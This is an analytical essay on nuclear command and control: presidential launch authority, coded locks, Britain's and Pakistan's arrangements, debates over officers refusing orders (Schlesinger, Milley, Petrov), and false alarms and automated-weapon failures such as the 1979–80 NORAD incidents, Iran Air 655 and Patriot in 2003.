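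In practice the president depends heavily on officers. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* argues that when only one person can decide, whoever supplies that person's information and criteria has enormous influence. In *Cold War's End Leaves Danger of Nuclear War*, Scheer (1999) describes how Butler rehearsed a telephone call once a month in which someone playing the president told him that Soviet missiles were on their way and asked for his recommendation. In a real attack the president would have had about twelve minutes to choose, on Butler's advice, from options that Butler's staff had written.

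Lewis and Tertrais propose that Congress require the president, if time allows, to consult at least the vice-president, the secretary of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, without giving any of them a veto. They found no evidence that adversaries take a state less seriously because it decides collectively. The usual objection, that consultation is too slow, is persuasive when missiles are in the air but much weaker when a president is considering using nuclear weapons first, because he will often have hours or days.

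But consultation would not stop a president who had made up his mind. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first introduced in 2016 would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike, but it has never become law. Lewis and Tertrais dislike such proposals because they think Congress has little say in how a president uses forces it has paid for, and has avoided even its existing responsibility to decide on war. At present, only an officer who questioned or refused a president's launch order could stop it.

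### From civilian custody to coded locks

For a few years after 1945, the surest safeguard against unauthorised use was that soldiers did not have complete bombs. A 1946 law gave the bombs to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The military asked for custody in 1948, but Truman refused. Crews had to insert the nuclear core into early bombs before use, so civilians could keep the cores and let the military have the rest.

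Civilian custody of nuclear weapons ended during the 1950s because the armed forces wanted weapons ready within minutes and engineers began to seal the core inside the bomb. Eisenhower transferred more and more finished weapons to the military. By the time Kennedy took office, a crew that had a weapon usually had everything needed to use it.

The problem was most obvious in Europe, where allied pilots and missile crews trained with American warheads. Members of Congress who toured the bases in 1960 found some of these weapons under very light American guard. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in NATO countries. Four months later, during the missile crisis, he still had to rely on orders to the American custodians of the Jupiter missiles.

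A permissive action link is a lock built into the weapon that prevents it from arming until someone enters the right code. Later versions allow only a few attempts. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, stresses that such a lock delays unauthorised use but cannot rule it out, since people with enough skill and time might get round it. The delay gives guards time to recover a stolen weapon. The lock also means that an officer who has a weapon needs someone else's agreement before he can use it.

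The weapons in Europe got the locks first, while SAC resisted them for its own weapons. Its commanders objected that an attack on Washington or on the radio network could stop the codes from reaching crews, leaving the surviving American forces unable to use their weapons. They also thought that their own screening of personnel and their rule that no one handled a weapon alone were protection enough. SAC's bombs received locks during the 1970s, and its Minuteman missiles received a coded device in the underground launch centres rather than in the warheads.

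Navy submarines had no such lock during the Cold War. A crew could launch its missiles even if it had lost contact with Washington, though many sailors had to cooperate. According to published accounts, American crews since the late 1990s have needed a key kept in a safe to launch, and the combination to the safe comes with the launch order.

SAC's objection had some merit, but it was also an objection to the lock's purpose. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander with predelegated authority must be able to make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone below him. He needs the codes, and if the president hands them out in advance, the locks mainly protect against thieves and junior officers.

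### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

Bruce Blair, who had served on a Minuteman launch crew in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that SAC had accepted McNamara's locks but set the code to eight zeros. He said that his crew's checklist required them to make sure nobody had dialled in any other digits, and that this practice continued until 1977. If he is right, this is one of the clearest cases of deliberate resistance in the nuclear record, because the officers responsible would have kept the locks while making them useless.

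In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman missile. This did not address Blair's claim that crews had kept the panel set to zeros, and he did not withdraw it. Blair had been trained to operate the equipment, but he was describing it thirty years later, after becoming a well-known critic of American nuclear policy. His account is credible but not proven, and a crew checklist from those years would do more to settle the question than further testimony.

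Whichever is true, a single officer could not have started a war. The two officers in a launch centre had to turn their keys together, and in a complete system the officers in a second centre had to agree. If the crews knew the code, four officers could have launched without the president.

### Always, never and who decides

Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, developed the always/never dilemma from cases like these. Nuclear weapons must always work when leaders order their use, and must never be used by accident or without authorization. Handing out codes in advance helps meet the first requirement but undermines the second, and locks do the reverse. Feaver and Geers add civilian control as a third requirement, because a military government could in principle solve the original dilemma perfectly without giving civilians any part in the decision.

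Feaver distinguishes assertive control, in which political leaders keep the weapons unusable until they choose to release them, from delegative control, in which lower commanders have both the authority and the ability to use them. If communications break down, an assertive system fails safe, so nobody launches even if the leader wanted to retaliate, while a delegative system fails deadly, because the crews can still fire. The Soviet Union's semi-automatic Perimeter system was meant to ensure retaliation without trusting every crew.

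Narang objects that the two categories treat a decision about timing as permanent. All nuclear states must at some point give the people holding the weapons the ability to fire them, or the weapons are useless, and states differ mostly in when they do it. *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux 2019) therefore adds a third type, conditional control, in which leaders hold the weapons tightly in peacetime but release them early in a crisis. Arceneaux expects a state's choice to depend on whether it faces an enemy with stronger conventional forces, how serious the domestic threats to its government are, and how independent its armed forces are.

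This is an improvement, because inspecting a country's storage sites in calm times would reveal little about who could fire the weapons during a war. But the evidence for most countries is thin because governments hide these arrangements. Outsiders often infer them from the state's strategy, so the facts used to test the theory can be inferences from the theory itself.

### Britain

Britain's own nuclear weapons are all Trident missiles on submarines. The prime minister alone decides on their use, though Lewis and Tertrais note that parliamentary governments tend to expect such a decision to be collective. According to Narang, the crew has everything it needs on board to launch the missiles, without a code from London. By Feaver's standard, this is highly delegative control, even in peacetime.

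Each new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the submarine commanders, who are to open it only if an attack has destroyed the government. The possible instructions reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, and leaving the decision to the commander. The letter is a form of predelegation, though it covers fewer officers and fewer circumstances than Eisenhower's instructions did.

In the 1960s the Royal Navy rejected coded locks for its missiles. It argued, according to a 2007 BBC investigation, that suggesting its officers might disobey orders was insulting. British governments have been willing to trust those officers, and submarine crews can fire without receiving a code from anyone. In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy twelve F-35A aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs for NATO. Those bombs, however, have coded locks and remain in American custody, so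 British pilots will need an American president's permission to use them.

### Pakistan after November 2025

Pakistan's forces are weaker than India's, and it relies on the threat of using nuclear weapons first if an Indian invasion succeeds. Narang thought in 2019 that Pakistan kept its weapons under tight central control in peacetime, with the components stored separately, but would probably assemble them early in a war and give field units the ability to fire them. Units with short-range Nasr missiles would be the most likely to get that ability, because they would be close to the fighting and India might cut their communications. Pakistani officials have said that the weapons have coded locks, but it is not publicly known how far those locks would restrict a unit in the field.

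Formal authority over Pakistan's nuclear weapons belongs to the National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs and whose members include ministers and the service chiefs. Army officers have always run its secretariat, which handles planning and manages the weapons day to day. In November 2025 Parliament passed the 27th constitutional amendment, which made the army's position more formal. It abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, which an officer from any of the three services could in principle hold. It gave the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, the additional post of chief of the defence forces. It also created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command, to be responsible for the nuclear forces. The prime minister appoints this commander from the army, on the army chief's recommendation. Munir keeps his rank for life and has lifelong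 immunity from prosecution.

The government said that modern war required a unified command, and it could cite the fighting of May 2025 in support. A single commander might well reduce the risk that one service moves nuclear weapons without the others knowing. Under the amendment, the prime minister, a civilian, still formally chairs the body that would decide. But the army chief now nominates the officer in charge of the weapons, and a prime minister who wanted to delay their release to field units would have to rely on both men to carry out that decision.

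Pakistan's peacetime control looks more assertive than Britain's by Feaver's original test, because Pakistani crews probably cannot fire without help from the centre. Yet a British prime minister has much firmer political control over the people who can fire than a Pakistani one does. Coded locks strengthen whoever holds the codes, and in Pakistan that is more likely to be the army than the prime minister's office.

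## Is military resistance to a leader's order a danger or a safeguard?

An American president needs nobody's approval to order a nuclear attack, but needs other people to carry it out. Officers who delay or refuse might be taking over a decision that belongs to an elected leader, but they might also be preventing a disaster that nobody else could stop.

### The case for obedience

Voters choose the president and can remove him, but they have no say in which officers command the nuclear forces. Peter Feaver argues that in a democracy civilians have a right to be wrong, so officers may warn against a bad decision but must carry it out if it is lawful. Senator Marco Rubio made a similar argument at a November 2017 hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). He said that voters think about whom they would trust with these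 weapons, and that the country could not have "bunker lawyers" disobeying any order they disliked.

Officers who feel free to ignore reckless orders may ignore cautious ones too. On 27 October 1962 General LeMay wanted a full air attack on Cuba and Kennedy did not. If LeMay had followed his own judgment instead of the president's, the crisis could have ended in war. Doubts about obedience may also weaken deterrence, because an enemy might gamble that American officers would refuse to retaliate.

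### The case for someone who can refuse

Senator Bob Corker, who chaired the hearing, pointed out that nobody can revoke a nuclear launch order once the president has given it and others have verified it. Most arguments for obedience assume that someone can correct a bad decision later, but voters cannot remove a president within half an hour of the order.

Senator Tom Udall noted that the president is the only person in the nuclear chain of command allowed to act alone. An officer who can refuse an order in effect supplies the missing second person. Officers who obeyed every order would also carry out one based on a false alarm. Feaver told the senators that engineers could have built a launch system without people decades ago, but that every generation of leaders had thought this foolhardy.

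These positions are partly compatible, since the first is mainly about lawful orders and the second mainly about unlawful or mistaken ones. They conflict when an order is lawful but reckless, or when nobody can determine in time whether it is lawful.

### What the law asks of an officer

American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. General Robert Kehler told the hearing that this applies to nuclear orders too. He led US Strategic Command, which succeeded SAC in charge of the nuclear forces, from 2011 to 2013. A lawful order must come from someone with the authority to give it, and it must satisfy the law of armed conflict. The attack must serve a military purpose (necessity), be aimed at military targets, not civilians (distinction), and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain (proportionality). When a senator asked whether he would have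 disobeyed a president who ordered a nuclear first strike that failed this test, Kehler said yes.

Kehler believed the judgment was ultimately his, with advice from lawyers. If he had doubts, he would have said, "I have a question about this," and added that he was not ready to proceed. He said he did not know exactly what would happen then. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, thought the president would probably tell the secretary of defence to order the commander to comply. If that failed, the president could replace either of them, though McKeon called this a constitutional crisis. Neither witness could name the legal standard a commander should use, such as whether any reasonable person could think the attack proportionate.

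Refusal is riskier because, under the Manual for Courts-Martial, courts presume that a military order is lawful unless it is patently illegal. It may be far from obvious whether starting a nuclear war is illegal. McKeon thought attacking North Korea without an imminent threat would require a vote in Congress. Feaver replied that old United Nations resolutions on Korea might already provide some legal basis, and suggested asking lawyers.

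Lawyers review the prepared attack options in advance, but a strike that would be a proportionate response to a nuclear attack may be a crime if launched first. Kehler later wrote that more legal discussion would be appropriate if the situation was completely different from the one the planners had considered. This leaves much of the legal judgment to the commander when the order arrives.

The time available to question an order depends on whether, in Feaver's terms, the military is waking the president or the president is waking the military. In the first case, missiles may be on their way. Kehler said land-based missiles from Europe or Asia would take 30 to 40 minutes to arrive, and some launched by submarines less than 15. The commander and the president would choose a response from what Kehler called a playbook. In the second case, officers and lawyers may have hours to ask why the president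 wants an attack.

A few days after the hearing, General John Hyten, then the head of Strategic Command, said that if an order was illegal he would tell the president, the president would ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options. This sounds more realistic than a flat refusal, but it assumes a president who listens. Senator Chris Murphy had said the hearing was about a president he considered unstable. The duty to refuse unlawful orders offers little protection against an unstable president, because an unwise or irrational order can still be legal.

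### Schlesinger's instruction in 1974

James Schlesinger, Nixon's last secretary of defence, is the usual example of an official who guarded against an unstable president. In the summer of 1974, as the Watergate scandal was forcing Nixon out, Schlesinger supposedly told commanders to check any nuclear launch order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. An article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear sentences to ponder* (2016) calls this instruction "completely extralegal".

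The first press reports were milder. According to TIME, the New York Times reported on 25 August that Schlesinger and General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had kept unusually close control over the lines of command. A Pentagon official said Schlesinger worried that Nixon or an aide might contact military units directly to block the constitutional process, though he called this concern hypothetical. In 1983 the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that Schlesinger had asked Brown to promise that the Chiefs would not act on such orders. UPI (1983) reported that the Chiefs were sceptical of his fears.

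The historian Stanley Kutler called the story a myth in History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*. He found no documents to support it and thought it all came from Schlesinger. The messages Schlesinger sent to commanders on 9 August were routine statements of loyalty to the new president, and one general told Kutler he found Schlesinger's message insulting. In The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History*, the historian Gil Troy responds that nobody would write down such an instruction. He may be right, in which case the lack of documents is not evidence for or against the story. According to Pearls and Irritations, Troy also suspected that Schlesinger had leaked the story himself.

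Axios' *First look* (2022) reported a new witness, an unnamed officer who told the author Garrett Graff that he had seen a message one night in Bavaria. As he remembered it, the message said no troops should deploy unless Kissinger co-signed the order. If he is right, someone did write an instruction down. But he was paraphrasing from memory after almost fifty years, and the words he recalled were about troops, not nuclear weapons.

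This difference matters for deciding whether Schlesinger was resisting Nixon. Brown, quoted by Taylor in a popular history magazine, said that a president could not normally get an order to troops without the Pentagon knowing, because orders had to pass through a high command centre. Schlesinger was defending the chain of command if he told officers to reject orders that bypassed this process, but he was taking a power the law did not give him if he claimed a veto over a nuclear order that came through the proper channel. There is fairly good evidence that he told officers to reject irregular orders, and much weaker evidence that he claimed a veto. Requiring Kissinger's signature would have been irregular either way, because the secretary of state has no place in the military chain of command. Nixon is not known to have given any order that would have tested the arrangement.

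### Milley and the last weeks of Trump's first term

On 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi telephoned General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask whether President Trump could launch nuclear weapons. In *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, Milley (2021) recorded telling her that only the president could order a launch, that the president "doesn't launch them alone", and that there was no chance of an illegal launch. According to CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications* (2021), he also told her that he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health. He then met senior officers "to refresh on these procedures" and told the acting secretary of defence, Christopher Miller, about the call.

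*Peril*, by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, gives a more dramatic account of Milley's instructions, as summarised in The Japan Times (2021). Milley told officers to "do the process" of consulting him first if they received an order to attack. He asked each of them to agree aloud and reportedly considered their answers an oath. According to the book, he knew he was "pulling a Schlesinger".

The two accounts are compatible. The chairman is not in the chain of command, but official directives put him in what Milley calls the chain of communication. According to his memo, the procedures require a conference to verify a nuclear order, and the secretary of defence, the chairman and lawyers use it to discuss the order's legality and proportionality. If that is right, Milley was only repeating the rules when he told officers to include him. Milley does not explain there what officers should do if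 the president refuses to wait for the conference. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes the blog Restricted Data, has found nothing to suggest that such advice is binding. On his reading, an officer who held up a verified order until Milley joined the call would have been disobeying the president. Milley also went too far in promising that an illegal launch was impossible, because a procedure cannot guarantee that the people in the conference will recognise an illegal order or refuse it.

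Critics were angrier about Milley's two telephone calls to General Li Zuocheng of China, on 30 October 2020 and 8 January 2021. Milley testified that he knew Trump was not planning to attack China and that it was his job to reassure the Chinese, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. Army Gen. Milley defends calls to Chinese* (2021). He said he had coordinated the first call with Defence Secretary Mark Esper and the second with Miller's office, as reported in DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021). The historian Richard Kohn told PolitiFact that such calls fall within established practice.

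*Peril* also claims Milley promised to warn Li if the United States was going to attack. Miller said he had not authorised any such conversation and that, if the account was accurate, it was insubordination. Alexander Vindman, a retired officer who had testified against Trump in his first impeachment, said that if the story was true, Milley had usurped civilian authority and should resign. Milley said he had told Li he would call, but only to persuade him that no attack was coming.

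The reassurance is easy to defend because it told China what the president intended. A real promise to warn China of a lawful attack would be indefensible, even to someone who thinks officers should have wide freedom to refuse orders, because an officer who won't take part in an attack can tell his own government without warning the enemy.

### The dispute since 2025

After Trump returned to office, his administration made such conduct riskier for officers. In January 2025, a few days after President Biden pardoned Milley, the new secretary of defence, Pete Hegseth, withdrew Milley's security detail and ordered an inquiry into his conduct. In February Hegseth announced he was replacing the most senior lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He said he did not want them to be roadblocks to a commander-in-chief's orders.

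That November, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence agencies released a video telling service members they could refuse illegal orders. Trump called this seditious behaviour, punishable by death. The Pentagon investigated one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, who as a retired Navy captain is still subject to military law. In January 2026 Hegseth censured him and moved to reduce his retirement rank, and in February a federal judge temporarily blocked the punishment.

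The lawmakers were repeating a rule that Kehler had described to the Senate without causing a scandal. But they did not say which orders they meant, and critics thought this invited soldiers to doubt orders in general. The question had practical importance because American forces were then killing people on boats that the government said carried drugs, and many lawyers considered those attacks illegal.

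Replacing the lawyers probably matters more for nuclear orders than the video does. In 2017 Kehler said legal advisers were not reluctant to raise objections. Senator Edward Markey doubted that people the president had hired would resist him if he insisted. It is not publicly known whether the new appointments have changed the advice a president would get in a nuclear conference, but they give Markey's doubt more weight.

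### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov is the most famous person who may have prevented a nuclear war after a false warning, but he did not refuse a leader's order. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre outside Moscow, when the early-warning system reported five American missiles with its highest level of confidence. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) states that his procedure was to report the alert up the chain of command immediately. He instead telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

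Petrov could not have launched anything himself. His report would have gone to more senior officers and perhaps to the political leaders, who would have had minutes to respond. Nazir and Imtiaz write that retaliation would have been "almost certain", but they give no evidence. Ground radars would have found no missiles, and someone above Petrov might have wondered, as he did, why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five. Reporting an attack would have made a fatal mistake more likely, but nobody knows by how much.

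Petrov said years later that he had been far from certain that night. If so, he reported a guess to his superiors as fact. If he had been wrong, they would have lost the few minutes of warning that his post existed to give them. He could have reported the alarm and added that he thought it was false.

### Why famous refusals can mislead

A fair test of officers' discretion has to count the cases that ended badly as well as those that ended well. People remember Petrov because he was right and Arkhipov because he calmed the captain of the *B-59*, but when an officer departs from his instructions and it ends badly, they tend to call it insubordination or an accident. The Soviet generals who shot down Major Anderson also relied on their own judgment, and so, apparently, did the Indian officers whose missile landed in Pakistan in 2022.

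Petrov's success is also weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems, because every known warning of a nuclear attack has been false. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have been right every time so far. At the 2017 hearing, Senator Jeff Merkley mentioned more than a dozen false alarms since 1960, or about one every five years. Silver puts the yearly risk of any large nuclear war at 0.35 per cent, which is probably too high for a surprise attack alone. Even at that rate, false alarms would outnumber real ones by about sixty to one. Petrov's reasons are better evidence of his judgment. Nazir and Imtiaz stress that he understood how the satellites worked and knew that they could fail.

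Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. He thought any of them would have raised the alarm, and if he was right, the outcome depended on who was on duty.

American missile crews also learn to comply. In the 1970s Major Harold Hering, who was training at Vandenberg, asked how he could know that a launch order from the president was valid. The Air Force discharged him, as Wellerstein recounts on Restricted Data. There is a good reason for this training. Kehler, who had worked in a launch centre, said that a crew had no way to tell whether a target was legal and had to rely on people higher up. McKeon said the system was designed to spare a 23-year-old lieutenant that decision. So nobody should expect a launch crew to behave like Petrov. Any refusal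 would have to come from a few senior people, and there is almost no record of how they would behave. When Senator Cory Booker asked for examples from the past fifty years of American officers refusing unlawful orders, Kehler gave none and said that lawyers and commanders had raised and settled such issues before anyone issued the orders.

### Working and shirking

Feaver's theory of civil–military relations gives a way to judge these cases without relying on how they ended. Borrowing from economics, it treats the civilian leader as a principal, who wants something done, and the military as an agent, who does it and knows more about the details. Officers are "working" when they do what the leader would want if he knew what they know, and "shirking" when they follow their own preferences instead. Shirking includes slow compliance, leaks and inflated estimates of what an operation would cost.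 Laird's attempt to postpone the 1969 alert was shirking if, as the article quoted in Marginal Revolution says, he made excuses in the hope that Nixon would forget the order.

The usual remedy is to watch the agent and punish disobedience. In its simplest form, the theory expects an officer to shirk when

*g* > *p* × *c*,

where *g* is what he gains by getting his own way, *p* is the chance that the leader finds out, and *c* is the cost of the punishment. An officer who refuses openly makes *p* equal to 1, so he has to care a great deal about the matter. Quiet filtering needs much less conviction, which is one reason to trust it less. Punishment may not deter an officer who expects to die in a nuclear war within the hour.

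An officer's discretion helps a leader most when the officer knows something the leader does not, shares the leader's aim, and leaves the leader able to reverse the decision. Admiral Martin met all three conditions when he launched aircraft to defend the *Liberty* in 1967 and then recalled them. Petrov met the first two, but he made his decision harder to reverse by hiding his doubts. LeMay's plan to attack the Soviet bombers on his own initiative failed the third, because nobody could have undone the attack.

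Letting commanders hold fire is usually safer than letting them fire on their own authority. If a commander says he isn't ready to proceed, the president can repeat the order or replace him. Delay is dangerous when an attack may destroy the weapons before anyone can use them. But, as Merkley pointed out, the United States keeps missiles on submarines partly so that it can retaliate without having to decide within minutes.

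Officers can also prevail without disobeying or evading orders. *Principals with Agency* examines decisions on special forces, cyber operations and nuclear policy from Reagan to Obama. Obama wanted to reduce the role of nuclear weapons and had expert advice from outside the military, but he ended up with the policy the military preferred. The article argues that civilians often choose to defer because opposing military advice is politically hard.

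The theory is least useful when the leader himself is the danger, because its standard for officers' conduct is what the leader would want. It offers no guidance on what Schlesinger should have done if Nixon had become irrational. Udall suggested that the law could require a second official, such as the vice-president, to approve a first strike. McKeon thought it unwise to dilute the president's authority, and said that hard cases make bad law. Requiring a second official's approval would at least be a legal and public check, and an officer would no longer have to decide alone whether the president was fit to give the order.

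## What changes when a machine carries out the routine?

The armed forces train launch crews to work through a checklist without asking why, and software does this from the start. It has no career to protect and no loyalty to a service. If deliberate resistance were the main reason that leaders' orders fail, automation would be an obvious remedy, though it would also remove the officer who might refuse a mistaken order. But resistance is the rarest of the five kinds of failure, and automation affects each kind differently:

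1. *A routine runs because nobody stopped it.* Automation probably makes this worse. A program keeps running until someone intervenes, and it may finish before anyone thinks of doing so.
2. *People fit an order to an existing plan.* This problem remains. A conventional program can do only what its designers provided for, and it cannot ask a leader what he meant.
3. *An order or a report arrives late.* Automation helps most here, but it also passes on false reports faster.
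4. *A commander uses delegated authority in an unforeseen way.* If a machine may fire in stated circumstances, the authority passes to the people who defined those circumstances, perhaps years earlier. They know less about the crisis than a captain on the scene does.
5. *Someone deliberately resists.* The crew can no longer do this, but the people who write, configure and maintain the system still can. If Blair was right about the Minuteman codes, SAC's officers did something similar with a lock.

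### A faulty chip, June 1980

At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC's command post showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed the incident for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which ran the warning system and had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon a display at the Pentagon's command centre showed missiles too, and according to a timeline published by the National Security Archive, it indicated at one point that 220 had already landed.

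The machine error was small. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the equipment that assembled these messages randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

This fault led to an alert because of the procedures around the chip. No program compared the outgoing message with what the sensors had detected, and NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack, even one that NORAD contradicted. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, blamed faulty procedures and insufficient software checks.

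The takeoff of the Pacific Command's airborne command post during the alert had very little to do with computers. The Pentagon's duty officer called a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior officers, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under the rules, a conference at that level also meant preparing for war by getting the command post ready for takeoff. The plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was wrong.

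People also stopped the alert from going further. Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had decided the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers fit no pattern a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. GAO told Congress in 1985 that false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions are reasonable, because starting bomber engines is far short of attacking, but Soviet observers might have noticed it.

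On 6 June, while trying to find the fault, NORAD ran the system as it had been set up three days earlier. The false warnings returned, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

### Test data, November 1979

It helped the officers in June that random twos do not look like an attack. The false data on 9 November 1979 came from a simulation designed to look like one. NORAD was testing software on the same computers that handled live warnings, and the simulated mass attack appeared on the real displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

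Press reports said that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats this. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the simulation was already running on the computers and passed "inexplicably" into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. Either way, the displays correctly showed the data they had received, and the main error was testing on a live system. The organisation had already made this mistake in 1962, when a test tape caused the false alarm at Moorestown.

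Officers doubted the warning because relations with Moscow were fairly calm and the radar sites they checked with had detected no missiles. NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, later described being woken at three in the morning by a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then getting a second call that put the number at 2,200. He was about to telephone Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980. June is more likely, since that alarm began in the middle of the night and 2,200 is the kind of number the faulty chip produced. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, had received a warning call of his own in October 1979, when a falling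 rocket body appeared on radar as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

### How likely is it that an alarm is real?

Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, and on a day without an attack it gives a false alarm one time in 10,000. This sounds like an excellent sensor. But in 100 million days there would be about 100 attacks, of which it would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm means an attack is therefore

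99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1 per cent. Detecting every attack would hardly change this result, because nearly all the alarms come from the days without one.

A second sensor of the same quality makes warnings much more reliable if it fails independently of the first. Both sensors would detect about 98 of the 100 attacks, and both would give a false alarm on the same day only once, so two alarms together would mean an attack about 99 per cent of the time. This is why the American system used satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile itself. But if one false alarm in a hundred came from a fault that affects both sensors, such as one in a shared computer, there would be about 100 false double alarms, and two alarms together would mean an attack only about half the time. In November 1979 three command posts saw the same apparent attack, but their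 agreement was weak evidence because their data came from the same source.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. If leaders in a crisis put that likelihood at one in a thousand that day, a single alarm from the same sensor would be real about 91 per cent of the time. Crises also produce more false alarms, as happened in 1962 after emergency changes to the radar network. If false alarms became ten times as common, the figure would drop to about 50 per cent. Someone would have to choose these numbers in advance for a program that judged whether alarms were real, and no one has the data to choose them well.

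Real sensors were much noisier than this one. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, besides more than 3,700 routine ones. Four alarms in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference, about one every 137 days. No one has ever called a missile attack conference, the final stage, which brings in the president. The system's operators therefore dismissed warnings several times a week and had to stay alert to the next one.

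### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The *Vincennes* had Aegis, a network of radar and computers that was then the Navy's most advanced air defence system.

The computers had correctly tracked the airliner flying slowly and climbing, but the crew decided that it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Crew members also reported an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14s, but Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* reports that the ship's recordings contain only the airliner's civilian signal, and that a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, had judged the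 aircraft harmless seconds before the *Vincennes* fired.

Fogarty (1988), in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, thought that stress and unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a large part. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* noted that the Navy had worried for weeks about what the inquiry would say about Aegis. The Navy had an interest in blaming the crew, but the recordings support the finding that the crew erred. The equipment made their mistake easier, because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude and someone had to read it from a smaller display and call it out.

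The captain, Will Rogers, was using his authority to defend his ship, and no leader in Washington wanted an airliner shot down. This is the fourth kind of failure, and it happened even though the machine worked. It is also the strongest argument for giving software a larger role, because a program would not have mistaken a climb for a descent. But a program still needs a rule about when to fire. A rule to shoot at any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored radio warnings would have covered the airliner, whose crew did not answer the ship's calls.

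### Patriot in 2003

American forces in Iraq gave the machine a larger role. Patriot, a ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, leaves its crew little time to examine each target. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* lists three mistakes in March and April 2003. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, and another battery tracked an American fighter, whose pilot responded by attacking the battery's radar.

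The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) says that Patriots also destroyed all nine of the Iraqi missiles they engaged, which saved lives. The two friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of the eleven targets, the figure that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

The Tornado case shows how the machine's errors and the procedures combined. Patriot's software classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery received no friendly identification signal from it. The crew had about a minute to decide and no link to their headquarters, which might have identified the aircraft correctly. They made the decision to fire by following their rules, but all their information came from the machine.

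The shootdown of the F/A-18 is an unusual example of the second kind of failure, in which an order meets an existing routine. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes that commanders had put the launchers on standby after the first accident to give people more control. When a false missile track appeared, headquarters told a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The officer who gave the order apparently expected to decide afterwards whether to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, whereas a human crew might have asked what the officer meant.

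The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the accidents and judged, according to SpaceNews, that Patriot had too much autonomy, identified aircraft poorly and could not draw on other sensors. MIT Technology Review quotes the board's description of the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and says the coalition deployed too many batteries, 62, because intelligence had overestimated Iraq's forces. The coalition flew about 41,000 flights, and Patriot had only nine Iraqi missiles to engage. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very small error rate was likely to kill someone, for the same reason that most missile warnings are false.

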